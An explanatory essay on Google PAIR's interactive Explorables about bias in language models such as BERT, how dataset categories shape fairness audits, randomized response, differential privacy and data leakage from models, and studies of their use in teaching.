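Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?* explores bias in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to predict words hidden in books and Wikipedia articles. Readers type a sentence with a blank and see which words BERT rates most likely to fill it. One ready-made pair of sentences is "In New York, they like to buy _" and the same sentence about Texas. BERT's predictions lean toward cattle and horses for Texas, and toward clothes, books and art for New York.

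The same method shows that BERT predicts an earlier birth year for Elsie than for Lauren, and more typically masculine jobs for Jim than for Jane. PAIR points out that these associations have some basis in fact, since Elsies do tend to be older. They become harmful when someone builds BERT into other software. A recruiter who assumed that every doctor was a man would be sexist, and hiring software built on BERT could make the same assumption.

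Google researchers had already tried to remove such associations. They trained a version of BERT called Zari on extra copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped, such as "gentleman" for "lady". Zari gives doctors and nurses an equal chance of being "he" or "she". In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the wider effect. They gave the models sentences such as "Maria studied [blank] at college" and counted the suggested words that depended significantly on gender. With nouns such as "poetess", the average fell from 1.0 per sentence pattern in BERT to 0.1 in Zari. With first names, it fell only from 3.4 to 3.1. The researchers hadn't swapped names, so Zari could still learn the same associations with them as BERT had.

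In another experiment, they replaced names beginning with A to M with names of a randomly chosen gender. The score for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2, while the score for names from N to Z, which they had not replaced, fell from 2.5 to 2.0. So swapping also helps with words that aren't on the list, but much less. Increasing dropout, a setting that randomly switches off parts of a model during training, worked better for names. It cut their score from 3.4 to 0.7, but the model became worse at working out whom a pronoun refers to.

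PAIR warns that other attempts to remove bias have moved it to where the original measure could not detect it, and recommends looking for actual harm in each use of a model. It also warns against treating BERT's predictions as a historical record. When the sentences begin with a year, the gap between its predictions of "he" and "she" shrinks from 1908 to 2018 by about the same amount for every job. In reality, some occupations changed far more than others, and accounting went from mostly male to mostly female.

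BERT is now a historical example, but its successors have their own biases. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. They asked each to imagine the writer of childlike sentences, such as one about a favorite doll or a Superman figure. Mistral Small 4 went against the stereotype in about 39% of its answers to the masculine sentences and 16% to the feminine ones. Qwen3.6 showed the opposite pattern, with 0% and 25%. GPT-5.5 showed no significant difference, but only because it followed the stereotype in about 90% of its answers to both.

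GPT-5.5 was far less even-handed in the second test, which asked whether it would be acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 to 7, its average answer was 1.0 if the victim was a woman and 6.1 if the victim was a man. An auditor who used only the first test would have missed the disparity.

The direction of bias has changed in hiring, the use that PAIR worried about. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared how models from GPT-3.5 to the current generation treated paired résumés. Only one model favored names that suggest a white applicant, and it also favored men's names. Models that favored names suggesting a Black applicant also tended to favor women's names. An employer who checked a current model only for bias against women, which Pearce found in BERT, could easily miss bias against men.

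## The Explorables on datasets and privacy, and their use in teaching

An audit can find bias only between the groups the auditor chooses to compare. Google PAIR's *Datasets Have Worldviews*, which Dylan Baker wrote in January 2022, is about that choice. The reader has a model that sorts drawings of shapes into shaded and unshaded, with some mistakes. To find out whether the model does worse on circles, triangles or rectangles, the reader sends the drawings to data labelers, who ask what to do with a lumpy blob that is none of the three.

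The reader can tell the labelers to make their best guess about a blob or to label it "other", and this choice affects the measured error rate for circles. Suppose the model gets 3 of 30 true circles and 5 of 10 blobs wrong. If the labelers count the blobs as circles, the error rate for circles is 20% (8 of 40). If they use "other", it is 10%, and the model no longer seems to have a problem with circles.

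The reader can also replace the three categories with different ones. In this invented example, the model misclassifies 20 of 100 shapes:

| Grouping | Group | Shapes | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By outline | Round | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| By outline | Pointed | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| By size | Small | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| By size | Large | 50 | 4 | 8% |

An auditor who groups the model's 20 errors by whether the shapes are round or pointed finds no bias, but one who groups the same errors by size finds that the model is wrong four times as often on small shapes as on large ones.

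Google PAIR says that collecting more detail doesn't remove the choice, because any description of the world leaves something out. One set of labels on a photograph of the Seattle skyline marks a "building" and a "tree", while another marks the same kinds of object as "structure, nonreligious" and "plant, non medicinal". The second set sounds odd to most readers only because they don't usually sort the world that way. PAIR advises people to ask who collected a dataset, why, who paid for it and where its supposedly true labels came from.

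Some groupings still matter more than others, as PAIR acknowledged when it ranked gender above shirt color. The essay also doesn't mention that an auditor who tries enough groupings on a small dataset will find a gap somewhere by chance. Any such gap is worth checking on new data.

### Asking a question without learning the answer

A team that wants to compare groups needs to know who belongs to each group, but people may not want to disclose this. In Google PAIR's *How randomized response can help collect sensitive information responsibly* (September 2020), Pearce and Ellen Jiang imagine a small college that surveys its students about plagiarism. The survey asks for age and home state but not names. Only one student is a 19-year-old from Vermont, so anyone with another student database can identify that student as a plagiarist. If the survey also asked for season of birth, about a sixth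 of the students would be identifiable.

A University of Washington data-science lesson describes how an organization in Massachusetts published hospital records without names in the 1990s. Latanya Sweeney, then a doctoral student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20. Six people in the city shared the governor's birthday, three of them were men, and only one of the three lived in his zip code. Sweeney found the governor's medical records and sent them to his office.

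Randomized response protects people by making each answer unreliable. In a survey about plagiarism, for example, every student secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads say "yes, I plagiarized" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. If a student's "yes" becomes public, the student can say the coin came up heads.

The college can still estimate the total. Suppose 40 of 200 students have plagiarized. About half of the 160 innocent students get tails, giving about 80 "no" answers. Doubling that gives an estimate of 160 innocent students, and so 40 plagiarists. But coins don't fall exactly evenly, and the typical error (one standard deviation) in the number of "no" answers is √(160 × ½ × ½), or about 6.3. Doubling makes that 12.6 students, or 6.3 percentage points, so the college might easily estimate 14% or 26% instead of the true 20%.

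A coin that rarely lands on heads would reduce the error but protect students' privacy less. If it lands on heads 10% of the time, the typical error falls to 2.1 points, but 40 of about 56 "yes" answers would come from real plagiarists. PAIR's solution is to survey more people. With a fair coin and 20,000 students, the typical error is 0.63 points.

PAIR mentions differential privacy as a more flexible alternative. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's entry, and a computation M that involves chance. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

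Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In other words, changing one person's entry can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0, the results don't depend on anyone's data and are useless. The larger ε is, the weaker the protection.

PAIR's coin survey fails this test. A plagiarist never says "no", so a "no" proves that the student is innocent. An innocent student says "no" half the time, and no finite ε makes e^ε × 0 as large as ½. The version in the University of Washington lesson fixes this with a second coin flip. Students who get heads tell the truth, and those who get tails flip again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. A plagiarist now says "yes" three-quarters of the time and an innocent student a quarter of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The typical error for the 200 students is 6.1 points, slightly lower than before.

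But the second coin makes a "yes" more incriminating. In PAIR's one-coin version, 40 of about 120 "yes" answers come from plagiarists (33%), compared with 30 of about 70 in the two-coin version (43%). Differential privacy limits how much any answer can reveal, and the most revealing answer in PAIR's version is a "no", which few students would mind giving. One coin is therefore a reasonable simplification for plagiarism, but a poor choice for a question such as how someone voted, where either answer could cause trouble.

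Even a strong privacy guarantee doesn't prevent all harm from research. The lesson gives the example of Roger, a London doctor who smokes in 1950. After a study links smoking to lung cancer, an insurer could charge him more. The study would have found the link without Roger's data, so this doesn't violate differential privacy. Differential privacy also doesn't hide what a group does. The fitness app Strava published a map of popular running routes that protected individual runners but revealed American military bases in Afghanistan.

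### Models that remember people

A model can reveal its training data even if nobody publishes the data. Google PAIR's *Why Some Models Leak Data* (December 2020) begins with a soccer field. A model learns from the players' positions which team would reach a loose ball first, and colors each spot on the field accordingly. The essay then hides the players, moves them and has the reader guess from the colors where the yellow team's goalkeeper is.

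The Explorable then treats the same numbers as the salaries of 22 employees. A union might build a model of these salaries, with years of experience as an input, to test whether a company pays men and women fairly. This model divides the chart into hundreds of small squares and makes a separate prediction for each, so it can memorize individual salaries. Someone who looked up the employees' start dates on LinkedIn could use the model to work out almost everyone's pay.

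Two straight lines, one for men and one for women, show the overall pattern and hide most individuals' salaries, but not the newest man's if nearly all the other men joined years ago. If the others all had exactly ten years' experience, the best-fitting line for men would pass through their average salary at ten years and his exact salary at his own level of experience. The line would tilt if his pay changed but barely move if a typical employee's did.

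Sometimes just knowing that a person is in a dataset reveals something private. The MIT lecture notes *Data Privacy and Security* give the example of a model trained only on patients with HIV. An attacker who can tell that someone's record was in the training data learns that the person has HIV. The notes list several plausible defenses, such as rounding the model's output or adding noise to it, but warn that many such ideas don't work. Differential privacy appeals to researchers because its guarantee doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker will try.

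### Why small groups lose accuracy first

Pearce explained how to train a differentially private model in Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* (January 2022). A model normally learns in many small steps, each of which uses training examples to adjust the model's settings in the direction that would reduce its errors. Private training limits how much any one example can contribute to each adjustment, which engineers call gradient clipping, and then adds random noise to the combined adjustment. With the right amounts of both, an observer can hardly tell whether the model was trained on a given example or on a different one in its place.

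Privacy reduces accuracy less when there is more training data. Pearce used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 7,500 training examples, a model could reach 90% accuracy only with extremely weak privacy. With 60,000, it could reach 90% with stronger privacy than almost any real system then used.

Private training lowers accuracy mainly on unusual examples. A "3" that looks like a "2" is among the first digits the model gets wrong. This can be useful when the example is mislabeled, like the frog labeled "cat", because the model should ignore it. But private training also suppresses examples that are correct but rare. A "1" that slants to the left is as easy to read as any other, but few people write it that way, so the model has few examples to learn from.

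To measure the effect on a small group, Pearce trained models to tell "1" from "7" and turned some of the digits on their side. Models trained without rotated digits did no better on them than guessing. When 5% of the training digits were rotated, only models with a lot of data and weak privacy learned to tell them apart. At 10% or 20%, models could do well on both upright and rotated digits with stronger privacy and no extra data.

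This happens because clipping limits how much each example can change the model, while the noise is the same size for rotated and upright digits. If 5% of 10,000 digits are rotated, the model learns about rotated digits from 500 examples and about upright ones from 9,500. The noise can drown out the signal from the rotated digits and leave the signal from the upright ones almost intact, and overall accuracy will still look good.

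The same thing happens with data about people. Google PAIR cites a medical model in which differential privacy reduced the influence of Black patients' data and increased that of white patients' data. Weakening the privacy protection to fix this carries its own risk, because people in small groups are also the easiest to expose. Repeating their records in the training data also weakens their privacy. PAIR recommends collecting more data from underrepresented groups, but a leak would harm those groups most.

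### Private language models since 2025

In September 2025, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) announced a Google model with a billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. It was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy throughout. Its ε is at most 2, with a tiny added allowance, δ, for cases where that limit fails.

In the technical report, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested for memorization by giving the model the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data. It completed none of them from memory. All the earlier Gemma models had memorized some.

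Privacy protections still made VaultGemma considerably less capable. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%. GPT-2, a slightly larger OpenAI model from 2019, scored 6%, though it beat VaultGemma on some other tests. Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not a person. If a fact appears in only one sequence, Sinha and McKenna wrote, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but it may know one that appears in many. Someone whose address is on dozens of web pages therefore gets much less protection than one would expect from the small ε.

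A privately trained model may also make false statements about facts it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) gave an older model further training on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products newer than the model, then had it write articles on the same topics. After ordinary training, 37.7% of its claims about the AI topics were correct. With private training, the share fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and to 31.6% at ε = 8, which was no better than the 32.9% it scored before the extra training. VaultGemma also made more false statements than ordinary Gemma models. A fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it, much as Pearce's models needed enough rotated digits.

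Companies can now use private training more easily, at least in the last stage, when they adapt an existing model to their own data. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced the November 2025 release of version 1.0 of Google's free software for private training. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) showed engineers how to use it for this last stage. This protects only the data added at that stage, and anything the model had already memorized stays in it.

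### Links, lessons and evidence of learning

Dixon and Terry, by then PAIR's co-leads, write in *Responsible AI at Google Research* (2023) that later Explorables cover overconfident models and ways to detect bias in images. Wattenberg co-wrote another, listed on the bookmarking site Hatena, about models that suddenly stop memorizing and begin to generalize.

Google uses the series in its own teaching. Its *Fairness* page, for people learning about responsible AI, recommends *Measuring Fairness* and *Hidden Bias*, and its *Privacy* page links to the privacy essays. Outside Google, FlowingData, a data visualization site, featured the plagiarism survey the month it came out. Links like these bring in readers, but some may leave after a paragraph.

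Firm evidence that universities assign the essays is harder to find. The Washington and MIT courses teach differential privacy with their own examples and don't mention PAIR. Scott Hawley, a physicist at Belmont University, used Baker's shapes within two months of their publication, but in a public talk at a Christian study center in Florida, not in a Belmont course. In the talk, Hawley (2022), *Curves & Categories*, he asked the audience to group the shapes, then offered several ways to do it, such as shaded or unshaded, curved or straight, and big or small. He then asked which failures of automated classification come from the machine and which come from classifying things at all.

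Assigning an essay doesn't show that students learn from it. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested this kind of essay in a controlled study of more than 600 people recruited online. The study compared four interactive articles with traditional static materials and examined whether learning about one AI topic helped people with others. The articles covered datasets and bias, automated decisions, fairness and generative AI. The paper cites *Datasets Have Worldviews* as an example of such articles and concludes that they have potential for teaching critical thinking about AI.

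*Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education* describes a University of Utah experiment with interactive lessons on fairness for business students. Yan, Zhou and colleagues built the lessons and first used them in a six-week course in summer 2022. Only six students took the course. The three who answered the survey liked the lessons, as did the two professors, who had helped design them.

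The larger experiment had 413 participants, but the researchers excluded 31 who were studying computer science. The rest learned about disparate impact, a measure that compares how often two groups get a favorable decision, such as a loan. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text with simple images, the same lesson with a better chart, or a chart whose numbers they could change.

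Both charts helped students remember the material. Scores on repeated questions rose about 13 percentage points more for students who had a chart than for those who had only text and simple images, though the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 25 points. The interactive chart did no better than the static one. On harder questions that tested understanding, all three groups did about equally poorly.

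Only 16 of the 122 students with the interactive chart changed any of its numbers. The other 106 effectively had a static chart, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether interaction helps people learn. Seven of the 16 said it had helped them, but they may have been the most interested students to begin with.

PAIR can't assume that its readers will behave differently, and many of its essays depend on the reader moving something. Yan and colleagues proposed a follow-up study that would tell participants to use the interactive features. A teacher could give the same instruction in class, perhaps starting with the soccer game, where students have to make a guess about the goalkeeper before they see the answer.
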